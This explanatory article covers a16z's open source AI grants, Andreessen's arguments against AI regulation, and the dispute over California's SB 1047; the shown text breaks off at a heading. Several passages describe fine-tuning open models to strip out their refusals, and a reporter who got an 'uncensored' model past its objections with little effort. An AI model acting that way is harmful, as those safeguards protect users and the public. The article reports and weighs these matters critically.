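# The a16z Open Source AI Grants and the firm's case for open models and against AI regulation

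## What the grants are and who received them

Andreessen Horowitz, usually written a16z, is one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley and makes its money by buying stakes in young technology companies. AI is now a main line of its business. *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a new fund in August 2026, and *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* (The Information) covered the sale of two of the firm's AI startups, Cursor and OpenRouter, that summer.

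Since August 2023 the firm has also given grants, without taking a stake, to independent developers who work on openly available AI models and tools. Over the same period it has argued publicly against licensing AI developers and against making them liable for what other people do with their models.

### Open weights, fine-tuning, licensing and liability

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on text. Running the model means doing arithmetic with these numbers, so anyone who has the weights has the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access, so they can monitor how customers use a model, change the model, or cut off a customer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights.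 Anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and alter it, and the developer can't recall the copies.

a16z's usual phrase for such models and the public code around them is "open source AI". Stricter definitions ask for more. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, also wants developers to disclose what went into the training data, and none of the sixteen notable open releases compared in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) met that demand. Anyone who builds on such a release inherits the gap. Jon Durbin, who had a16z's support from 2023, documented most of the data behind his airoboros models, but according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Airoboros* entry he built one of them on Qwen1.5-110B, whose makers nowhere specified their sources.

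Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, to change its behaviour or teach it a skill. It costs a small fraction of the original training, so individuals can afford it. Companies fine-tune a raw model so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune a model so that it rarely refuses, and the makers of these versions call them "uncensored".

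a16z repeatedly discusses licensing and liability laws in its advocacy. Licensing laws require a developer to get official permission before building or releasing a model. They are unrelated to the software licences under which programmers publish code. Under liability laws, a developer doesn't need prior permission, but a regulator can penalise the developer, or a victim can sue, if the model causes harm or helps someone cause it.

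Open weights make both permits and liability awkward. A permit application is a routine expense for a company with a legal department but a real obstacle for one person with a few rented chips. For liability, suppose one developer publishes a model, a second fine-tunes the refusals out of it, and a stranger uses the altered copy to hurt someone. The original developer may never have heard of the altered copy, and could not have spotted the stranger and closed the account, as a company with a closed model could have. Much of the later dispute is over whether it would be unfair to make that developer pay, or whether the developer should have thought harder before publishing something irrevocable.

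### The program and its terms

a16z announced the grants on 30 August 2023. Matt Bornstein and Rajko Radovanovic wrote the post for the firm's infrastructure team, and their case for the program was about money and hardware. Hundreds of small teams and individuals were making open models more useful, Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023), in *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*, argued, but often lacked the means to finish their projects or to maintain them afterwards. Open source programmers have always had this trouble. The two thought it worse in AI, because even fine-tuning takes a lot of time on GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, and more of it as open models grow.

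a16z would give "grant funding (not an investment or SAFE note)" to close what it called a "resource gap". A SAFE note is a common startup contract that gives an investor shares later. Recipients could therefore continue their work "without the pressure to generate financial returns".

The second batch followed on 13 December 2023. In *Announcing Our Latest Open Source AI Grants*, Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) again stressed that the grants were not investments and described the recipients as builders of "critical pieces of the open source AI stack". The third batch came on 26 June 2025. In *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025) wrote of "hackers, researchers, and small teams" whose work supports AI development "outside of the major labs".

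Those phrases are the closest the firm came to publishing selection criteria. None of the three posts includes an amount, an application procedure or any conditions. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, published about a week after the launch, noted the missing figures, and a16z did not immediately respond to the outlet's request for comment.

Most of what is known about the grants' terms comes from one recipient, the former Microsoft engineer Eric Hartford. He told 404 Media that a16z had paid for the computing his project needed and had "no control of the project". He said the only stipulation was that a16z could decide, at release, whether he should thank the firm in public. He also mentioned a planned dinner for recipients, "in hopes that some startup ideas may spark". Because a16z makes money by finding startups early, it can benefit from knowing the recipients even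 if it never asks for a stake in their work. Hartford was describing only his own grant, and nothing shows that the others had the same terms.

The other recipients' thank-you notes at least show what the money was for, which was not always computing. The pseudonymous developer oobabooga wrote in *Acknowledge a16z support* that the grant would free up more time for "my independent work on this project". In *airoboros l2 70b 2.2.1*, Durbin thanked a16z for covering the costs of building models and tools. Hartford later added, in *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card (the description that accompanies a published model) by Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury, that his grant had helped him set up a home lab.

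There seems to have been no fourth batch. The June 2025 grants were still the latest in the infrastructure team's list of posts that autumn, and a16z's list from some point in 2026 had many funding rounds and podcast interviews but no new grants. The firm also runs Oxygen, a program that helps AI startup founders get GPUs, whereas the grants went to people and projects that mostly had no company to invest in, at least at the time.

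### The recipients

The three batches have 23 entries between them, some for a single person and some for a team.

Eight of the grants date from August 2023. *Import AI 339* (Clark, 2023) lists their projects, most of which involved fine-tuning or the data for it. Hartford's grant, the one that drew press attention, funded Dolphin, his open recreation of Microsoft's Orca model, built on weights that Meta had released. Hartford wanted to separate two things that companies usually train together, following instructions and refusing some of them, so that whoever runs the model decides what it should refuse. He pointed out that the information "is already in the base model".

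404 Media tried an early Dolphin model on a handful of questions that ChatGPT refused. When asked about suicide, Dolphin first gave a warning and a hotline number, then answered when the reporter insisted. It likewise objected to a request for a plan to round up a minority before partly complying. On a question about race and intelligence, however, it flatly rejected the racist premise, which an older uncensored model of Hartford's had partly accepted. These few prompts from one reporter show that a user could get past this model's objections with little effort, but they cannot establish how much such a model helps anyone do harm.

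a16z made no secret of this side of the program. In the launch post, Bornstein and Radovanovic put "removing censorship from LLM outputs" in their list of valuable community projects, next to research on LLM security. Nor was Hartford the only recipient to do it, since Durbin listed "(less aggressive) de-censoring" among the changes in one airoboros release.

Durbin's main interest was synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model instead of by people. Durbin's tool for generating it, *airoboros*, needs no human-written examples to start from and works with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so a closed model can produce training data for an open one. Of the remaining grants for this kind of work, one supported a synthetic data pipeline, one supported the fine-tuning of models for particular industries, and one supported a series of new fine-tuned language models.

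The rest of the first batch went to software for running models. The developer who publishes as TheBloke, in *Mistral 7B v0.1 GGUF*, and in many similar releases, takes other people's open models and quantizes them: he stores each weight with fewer digits, so that the file shrinks and the model fits on an ordinary computer, at some cost in accuracy. oobabooga's program puts a chat window on top of a model that runs on the user's own machine. (404 Media used it to test Dolphin, so the reporter was running one recipient's model in another recipient's software.)

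Clark's list also includes a library for "high-throughput LLM inference" (inference means running a model). This is almost certainly vLLM, because vLLM's *Sponsors* page lists a16z among five cash donors. Sequoia Capital's *Building the Future* recounts that vLLM's inventors borrowed a technique that operating systems use to manage memory, at a time when new models were multiplying and GPUs were scarce. Chip makers and cloud companies also lent vLLM hardware, so it depended much less on a16z than a lone developer would.

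*Boosting Open Source AI* and Best of AI's *Announcing Our Latest Open Source AI Grants* list the same seven recipients for December 2023. Bornstein and Radovanovic described this batch as a complement to the fine-tuning projects in the first, with a focus on tools for language models and on visual AI. The best-known recipient is probably Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers have used to train their models. Axolotl is a framework for fine-tuning, and SkyPilot lets people train and run models across several cloud providers. The LMSys team had made Vicuna, an open model, as well as software for serving models and Chatbot Arena, a platform for evaluating them. LLaVA is an open model that handles images as well as text. Deforum is a community and platform for AI animation, and lucidrains is a programmer who publishes open versions of influential model designs.

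By June 2025 the emphasis had moved to measuring and probing models. SWE-bench tests whether an AI system can fix real problems reported by users of software projects. ARC Prize sets reasoning puzzles that memorised answers should not help solve. Three grants went to work that is harder to classify. Andy Ayrey runs truth_terminal, a semi-autonomous AI agent with a following on social media. Pliny, another pseudonym, uses the wording of prompts to look for the limits of AI systems. Janus explores, in a16z's words, "the philosophical and creative frontiers of AI consciousness and capability".

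The other three grants resembled those in the earlier batches. Jaret Burkett's toolkits let people train image generators on consumer hardware, and Open WebUI lets them run a chat platform offline. SGLang is software for serving models at very large scale. Its two named developers, Ying Sheng and Lianmin Zheng, had already received a grant as part of LMSys.

| Type of work | August 2023 | December 2023 | June 2025 |
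|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Eric Hartford (Dolphin); Jon Durbin (airoboros); models for particular industries; new fine-tuned language models | Axolotl (Wing Lian) | none |
| Data | Synthetic data pipeline | Common Crawl | none |
| Software for running models | TheBloke; oobabooga; vLLM (probable) | SkyPilot | SGLang; Open WebUI |
| Image and animation models | none | LLaVA (Haotian Liu); Deforum (Huemin) | Ostris (Jaret Burkett) |
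| Benchmarks and evaluation | none | LMSys (also an open model) | SWE-bench and SWE-agent; ARC Prize |
| Open versions of published designs | none | lucidrains | none |
| Probing of model limits | none | none | truth_terminal; Pliny; Janus |

"Open source AI" describes the last batch only loosely. Radovanovic and Bornstein wrote that the batch was about understanding "the capabilities of frontier LLMs", and many of the most capable models are closed. Perhaps a third of the 23 entries are for people who publish models or altered copies of models, and they would have the most to fear from a rule about releasing them. Such a rule is much less likely to cover people who write benchmarks or maintain web archives, though a shortage of open models would hurt many of them indirectly.

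### What a16z wrote about policy in the announcements

The grant announcements contain very little about regulation. Bornstein and Radovanovic opened the first post with the belief that AI "has the power to save the world", which they thought could not happen without a healthy open source community. The words are close to the title of "Why AI Will Save the World", the essay in which the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had argued twelve weeks earlier for leaving open models unregulated. But they did not cite the essay in the text, and they did not discuss a law, a bill or a regulator in that post or the later ones. The December 2023 post is almost entirely practical. The third is political only in the broadest sense, in its closing thanks to the recipients for ensuring that AI "remains open, innovative, and accessible to all".

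Some people read the program politically from the start. Jack Clark, who writes the Import AI newsletter, called open source one front in an AI "culture war" between those who seek safety in central control and those who seek it in spreading models widely. He predicted that the grants would help a16z present itself as on the side of the "little guy" in coming debates about AI and power. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he was not a neutral observer, and he was interpreting the grants rather than reporting anything a16z had told him. His forecast was still a good one, since the infrastructure team that announced the grants did take up legislation in other posts. By the autumn of 2025, the same a16z list included both the third batch of grants and a piece objecting that California's Senate Bill 1047 would make developers liable for the "downstream use or modification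 of their models".

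## Andreessen's 2023 argument for leaving open models unregulated

Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" on a16z's website on 6 June 2023. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. The essay is nearly 7,000 words long, but its main passage on open source AI is a single paragraph in a list of proposals near the end. He gives his reasons earlier, in a general argument about AI regulation.

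### From fear of AI to a cartel

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) begins with the benefits he expects from AI, such as a patient tutor for every child and faster economic growth and scientific progress, and calls its spread a moral obligation. He then argues that every important technology has set off a moral panic, and that people are already using the panic over AI to demand new laws.

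He divides those people into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", terms economists took from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. The Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining the country, while the bootleggers got rich selling it illegally. In AI, the Baptists are those who sincerely fear a catastrophe. The Bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that startups and open source projects could not challenge. Andreessen thinks the Bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks then grew much larger.

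The essay doesn't specify what the barrier would be. Andreessen's partner Martin Casado did so that December, when he told the Senate that calls for "AI licensing" would lead to rules that the largest companies would exploit at the expense of startups (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*).

This argument has some merit. Large AI companies were asking for oversight. A later a16z op-ed in The Wall Street Journal quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wanted the most powerful systems monitored, on the model of United Nations weapons inspections. A House of Lords committee also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in its report on language models, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

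But Andreessen concedes that the Bootleggers win "even when the Baptists are right". If the Baptists are right, the danger is real, and the risk of capture is a reason to write rules that small developers can meet, or to exempt those developers. To justify having no rules at all, he also has to show that the danger is small or that existing law can handle it.

### Misuse and existing law

He accepts that attacking motives isn't enough and goes through five risks, rejecting four. AI won't decide to kill people, because it is mathematics and code that people own and control, and those who say otherwise offer no testable hypothesis. It won't destroy employment, since cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on other things, or cause crippling inequality, since its owners profit most by selling to everyone. On harmful output he is less absolute. Every country bans some content, he writes,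 and any platform that generates speech will have some restrictions, but censors never stop at the worst cases. (He doesn't consider how even those minimal restrictions would work on an open-weight model, which a user can fine-tune to remove them.)

The fifth risk is that AI will help bad people do bad things, and Andreessen agrees that it will. He thinks it is too late to prevent this by banning AI, because anyone can learn to build it from free courses and papers, and only a totalitarian state could stop them. He instead proposes enforcing existing laws against hacking, theft and terrorism, and using AI for defence, for example against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

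Andreessen writes that he is "not aware of a single actual bad use" that is still legal. Publishing fake intimate images of real people without their consent was one at the time, since Congress made it a federal crime only in 2025, with the Take It Down Act. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, named such images among the harms that unmonitored open models could make easier. Andreessen's fallback is to ban each new bad use when someone identifies it, which is roughly what Congress did. This approach is reasonable for harms that a society can survive while it drafts a law, but much less reasonable for an engineered disease.

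Criminal law also applies to the person who misuses a model, and usually not to the developer who released it. The essay doesn't discuss whether the developer should ever share the blame.

Andreessen's claim that AI is too easy to build for anyone to control is also hard to reconcile with his firm's evidence to the House of Lords committee. He calls AI "the easiest material in the world to come by", but a16z's *written evidence on Large Language Models* described the computing needed for advanced models as effectively out of reach of academic researchers. These can both be true, since running or fine-tuning a model is cheap and training a leading one from scratch is not. But then a government that wanted to regulate the most capable models would need to watch a few companies with enormous data centres, and would not need "jackbooted thugs" to seize anyone's home computer. Dario Amodei, who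 has an interest here too because he runs Anthropic, likewise calls the progress of AI unstoppable in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, but he thinks people can still choose the order in which things are built and how they are released.

### The plan, and competition with China

Andreessen concludes with a five-part plan. Large AI companies should build as fast as they can but get no protection from competition. Startups should face no obstacles and get no government help. Open source AI should "freely proliferate", with "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever", because it competes with the companies and, even where it loses, lets students and people without money learn and use the technology. Governments should work with industry on defensive uses. The last part is about China.

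Andreessen considers Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk, because the Communist Party sees AI as a means of controlling populations and intends to export it. His answer is Ronald Reagan's line about the Cold War, "We win, they lose." The threat from China is also his reason for rejecting delay as a low-risk precaution, which someone who doubts the other steps of his argument might still accept.

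That is an argument for speed, but it isn't obviously one for openness, since a Chinese laboratory can download American open weights like anyone else. The investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, made this point in early 2024 by comparing the release of advanced AI with publishing the secrets of the Manhattan Project. According to Fortune (2024), Andreessen replied that OpenAI had nothing like the Manhattan Project's security. If China can steal the weights anyway, keeping them closed mostly hurts everyone else. That is a fair answer about a determined state with good spies, but it doesn't work for the many people who could misuse a model and could never steal one.

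The case has become stronger since 2023 because Chinese companies began to release very good open-weight models, a reason Andreessen did not give at the time. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* says that 80% of developers who build with open source use Chinese tools. If the world is going to build on somebody's open models, an American restriction could hand the market to China. In *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) list China's rapid progress among the reasons Washington's focus shifted from pausing AI to winning a race.

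### The case put to the Senate

On 24 October 2023 Andreessen attended one of the AI Insight Forums, which Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held so that outside experts could advise senators. In his written statement, he repeated the plan from June and added that the development of open source code should stay unregulated. He also argued for open source on grounds of security, wider access and academic research, which he had barely touched on in the essay. Casado submitted these three arguments again, almost word for word, for the 6 December forum.

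The argument from access is that open models let a worldwide community shape AI, so that a few corporations can't decide what everyone's models will output. This is plausible, but somebody must first pay to train the model. Eric Hartford could build Dolphin, the uncensored model described earlier, only because Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, had published the weights of its own model. The argument from research is stronger. Universities can't afford to train large models, and a researcher who can only send questions to a company's servers can't examine the model's internals or be sure that the company won't change the model halfway through a study.

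The security argument comes from ordinary software. When programmers publish source code, Casado writes, "thousands, if not millions, of eyes pore over each line" and find flaws that would stay hidden in a closed product.

Reviewers can't read a model's weights the way they read source code. Source code consists of instructions written by people, so a reviewer can find the faulty instruction and propose a correction. The code that runs a language model is also readable, but it is short, and a reviewer can learn little from it about how the model will behave. That behaviour comes from the weights, which nobody wrote and which a reviewer sees only as numbers.

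Access to weights does help in other ways. The *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) cites research by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who found that auditors with access to a model's internals can mount stronger attacks on it, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it to see what it might do. This scrutiny relies more on testing the model than on reading through it for errors, and companies that sell closed models rarely allow it to outsiders. a16z has since signed a letter that makes the point more carefully. In a passage that Willison quotes, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) says that open weights let researchers "examine their behavior" and find vulnerabilities.

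The software argument depends on flaws being fixed as well as found. People who run a faulty web server want the fix because the flaw exposes them to attack. But someone using a model to help make a weapon wants to keep the unsafe version, and the developer can't recall it. The Wall Street Journal op-ed itself quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind making this point: once a model is out, "bad actors can potentially repurpose it for harmful ends".

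Many reviewers can miss a great deal even in ordinary code. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found new vulnerabilities in open source software whose code had been public for decades.

None of this means that the government should have restricted open weights. In 2024 the NTIA found too little evidence of added risk to justify restricting the models then available, but it kept the option of restricting later ones. For the time being, a16z got the result it wanted. But the agency based its decision on evidence that could change, while Andreessen's "whatsoever" rules out restrictions regardless of the evidence.

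### The claim that researchers had opened the black box

In his Senate statement, Andreessen said the problem of unreadable weights no longer existed. AI models are often called black boxes because their developers can't explain how the models reach their answers. In Casado's version of the passage, recent advances "have now solved this problem, ensuring the integrity of open source code models". The comparison with software depends on this claim, because if anyone could read a model's reasoning in its weights, public inspection would work much as it does for code.

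The claim was false, but the firm made it to two governments. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and on 3 November a16z published a letter to him claiming that recent advancements had "resolved this issue". Andreessen, his co-founder Ben Horowitz and Casado signed it, as did Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and others. McNamara (2023), a supporter of the letter, summarised it in *Open Source AI* and gave the main objection as the order's broad definitions, which he feared would hold back open source development. Horowitz called parts of the order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" in an interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024).

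The same sentence is in a16z's evidence to the House of Lords, much of which the firm adapted from its American submissions. Casado had written of America's place as a "technological beacon". The firm changed this to the UK's place for the Lords, but left in a line saying that "America's AI leadership is crucial".

Two of the signatories, Carmack and Casado, later admitted that the claim was wrong. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* collects their statements on the If Anyone Builds It site, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both strongly disagree with Andreessen and believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado acknowledged, when pressed, that it wasn't true. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner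 workings of models at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no attempt by a16z or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Links For February 2024*, "No AI researcher would support this claim", but LeCun, one of the most famous AI researchers, had signed it. Like Carmack, he may not have read it closely. In 2026 researchers can identify what many individual parts of a model respond to, but they still can't fully explain why a model gives a particular answer.

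Public scrutiny of open models is still worth having even if the claim is dropped, because outside testers can find dangerous behaviour, though they can't certify that there is none.

### "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

Andreessen published his second essay of the year on 16 October 2023, eight days before the Senate forum. It has about 108 short statements in 15 parts, by the count in the Wikipedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and most of the statements begin with "We believe". It covers technology and free markets as a whole, from energy to the meaning of life.

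*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) has only a few passages on AI, but they are strongly worded. Andreessen argues that AI can save lives "if we let it", so any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He considers the people who would die waiting for a technology but not those who might die because it came too soon. The two numbers need not be equal, but he gives no reason to think the second is zero.

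Near the end of the manifesto, Andreessen lists enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. One is the precautionary principle, the rule that people should show a new technology is safe before introducing it. He blames it for stopping the spread of civilian nuclear power. The list also includes monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, which is the only mention of regulation that Fortune (2023) found in the text. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, he includes "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" as names for a sixty-year campaign against technology. In June he had called misuse a real risk and asked governments to manage it.

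The manifesto never mentions open source or the grants that a16z had announced seven weeks earlier. Someone who accepts it would presumably oppose licences for closed models as much as for open ones. The case for treating open models as special is in the June essay and the Senate statement.

### Criticisms and replies

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the June essay, complains that Andreessen changes his account of what AI is to suit the argument. When Andreessen describes the benefits, AI is "infinitely compassionate", and when he dismisses the dangers, it is only code and wants nothing. Jacobs doesn't believe that AI will kill everyone either, but he thinks Andreessen answered the people who do by calling them a cult. That criticism is mostly fair, though Andreessen also asked what evidence would prove them wrong, which is a reasonable question.

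Jacobs also objects that Andreessen examines everyone's motives except his own. In the essay, anyone who receives a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is probably a Bootlegger. By the same test, an investor who profits when AI companies grow, and whose firm was soon giving grants to open source developers, would be under suspicion. Disconnect questioned the firm's motives from the start, presenting the essay as the firm's new story after its last one, cryptocurrency, had collapsed. Such suspicion is a reason to check Andreessen's claims carefully, as it is with OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but it doesn't show whether they are true.

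Critics of the manifesto focused more on its tone. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) described most of it as a familiar statement of faith in technology and said Andreessen "jumps the shark" near the end. Meyer (2023) stated the complaint in the title, *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

Andreessen defended both essays at length, but mostly with colleagues and sympathetic interviewers. He discussed the first with Casado and then with Thompson, who wrote in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* that he generally agreed with Andreessen about AI. Fortune (2023) reported that in July Andreessen expanded on the Baptists and bootleggers argument on a podcast that a16z sponsors, where another of the firm's partners interviewed him. He and Horowitz discussed listeners' questions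 about the manifesto. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, published detailed counterarguments, and Andreessen blocked him on Twitter.

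## SB 1047 and the Little Tech Agenda

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which proposed safety duties for developers of the largest AI models. Piper (2024) described him as one of the tech industry's favourite legislators until then. The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. Fortune (2024) reported that by July Wiener was comparing the fight between AI safety experts and venture capitalists to the one between the gangs in *West Side Story*. a16z was among the bill's most prominent opponents. Andreessen had attacked regulation in general in 2023, but the firm's claims about SB 1047 can be checked against the bill's text.

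### The bill as it stood in July 2024

Legislators amended SB 1047 repeatedly, and a16z's most detailed criticism is of the version dated 3 July. That version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied only to "covered models". A model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as many operations. A model was also covered if it was made by fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, could change both operation thresholds but not the $100 million figure.

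Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that specified tests. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm" and put reasonable safeguards in place. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

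SB 1047 proposed a liability regime rather than a licensing regime, since nobody would need the state's permission to train or release a model. The state's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages and order a developer to shut down or delete a model that had done harm or was an imminent threat to public safety.

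The rules on altered copies matter most for open models. The "developer" was whoever initially trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the 3 × 10^25 threshold. Models fine-tuned below that threshold, and even unmodified copies, were "covered model derivatives", and the original developer had to take reasonable steps to keep them from causing critical harm too.

### Wiener's letter and the Little Tech Agenda

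In his 1 July *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) accused the two investment firms of misinforming startup founders. He denied that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse, that the bill would effectively ban open source releases, and that it covered startups. He also complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill.

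Y Combinator made the prison claim, which was wrong because perjury means knowingly lying under oath. a16z had said that the bill would create "civil and in some cases criminal liability" for developers. That was true but incomplete, because the only criminal liability was for lying to the state.

Wiener, too, made a mistake when he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". Under the bill's text that week, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty for a breach of those duties even if nobody had been harmed.

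Four days later, a16z's founders published *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), their best-known political statement, though it was not a reply to Wiener. They define "Little Tech" as technology startups, as opposed to large established companies. They call bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, repeat the 2023 argument about regulatory capture, and promise to support or oppose politicians of either party based only on their position on policy toward startups.

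Most of the complaints in the Little Tech Agenda are about the federal government: its treatment of blockchain companies, its pressure on banks to drop certain startups, and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains. The Agenda mentions AI three times in passing, once as an industry it says regulators are about to hamper and twice as a technology for factories and weapons. It never mentions open source, SB 1047 or California. Very little of it is about people who publish fine-tuned models in their spare time, since they are not startups.

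In *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Karpf (2024) dismissed the Agenda as a venture capitalist's wish list. His best evidence is that Andreessen and Horowitz object when regulators stop large companies from buying startups. Investors profit from such purchases, but the purchases also remove the competitors that Little Tech is supposed to supply. Karpf goes too far when he says the Agenda has nothing to do with innovation, since it calls for more high-skilled immigration and nuclear power, which would benefit many people outside a16z's portfolio. But the items on acquisitions and capital gains are hard to explain as a defence of small companies against big ones.

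### a16z's reply, checked against the bill

On 2 August a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, answered Wiener in a fourteen-page letter. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued first that SB 1047 would reach startups, because even young AI companies "routinely exceed" $100 million in training costs. As evidence, the firm cited the many that had raised more than that from investors. But startups also spend that money on salaries, failed experiments and many different training runs, and the bill counted only the cost of computing for a single model. Training that model also had to take more than 10^26 operations. The letter does not name a startup that had trained such a model.

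a16z was right that the bill had no exemption for startups. A startup rich enough to train a covered model would have had the same duties as Google. When Wiener wrote that startups weren't covered, he was really predicting that they couldn't afford to be.

The letter's claim about modified models is much worse. According to a16z, the law would apply to anyone with access to a covered model who "modifies it in any way." As support, the firm quoted the bill's definition of a derivative, which does include copies with trivial changes. But the bill's duties fell on developers, and a person who made trivial changes was not a developer. The definition determined which altered copies the original developer's duties covered. Wiener had already written in May, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), that "teenagers tinkering with open model weights at home" would have no duties.

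a16z also miscounted the models that the bill would cover. The letter quotes the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and then says that at least three existing models exceed it: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. The numbers behind this claim are for the models' original training. The threshold applied to *additional* training of a model that was already covered, and original training had its own threshold of 10^26. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, well short of that. On the letter's own evidence, the number of covered models was zero.

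The firm was right in its broader point that the bill would cover more models over time. It cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the successor to a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have passed 10^26 operations in about eight months. But the companies building those successors were among the richest in the world.

A worked example shows how far an ordinary fine-tuner was from the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Suppose someone fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens, which is a lot for an individual:

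6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10^20 operations

The threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations is about 70,000 times the compute this job needs. One high-end chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish the job in about 290 hours, for perhaps $1,000 in rent. Reaching the threshold would take some 71 trillion tokens, over five times the 13 trillion used to train GPT-4, according to leaked specifications. With the largest Llama model, the threshold is still about 12,000 times the compute needed.

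It was fair to object that the fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost and that the Frontier Model Division could have lowered it from 2027. The committee had proposed that the Division follow the scientific evidence and international standards, but a small developer would still have been relying on an agency that didn't exist yet.

### The shutdown requirement

Wiener had written that a developer needed to be able to shut down only models within its control. a16z called this "not accurate". The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping any of three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, or all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The control condition appears only in the third, so a16z concluded that a developer had to be able to shut down a covered model anywhere in the world. Nobody can do that with weights that strangers have downloaded, so the requirement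 would have amounted to a ban on open releases.

The wording was careless, but a16z's reading overlooks another definition, under which an unmodified copy of a covered model counted as a derivative. A copy on a stranger's computer therefore fell under the last item, and the developer did not control it. The committee's analysis supports Wiener's reading. In it, the committee told the open source community that it could "rest easy", explaining that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that ran the model and leave the model unchanged. This also weakens a16z's warning that hackers would exploit kill switches inside models. In August, Wiener (2024) repeated to a member of Congress, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that the duty ended once a developer had released the weights.

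The claim spread anyway. Fei-Fei Li, a well-known Stanford computer scientist, wrote in a Fortune op-ed (2024) that the "kill switch" would "shackle open-source development". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), she also worried that programmers would not build on a model that somebody might switch off. That is a real risk for a startup that rents access to a closed model, but a much smaller one for someone who has downloaded the weights. Members of Congress who opposed the bill cited Li prominently. Lovely pointed out in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that neither they nor Fortune mentioned that a16z had backed her billion-dollar startup.

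### Whether the bill favoured closed models

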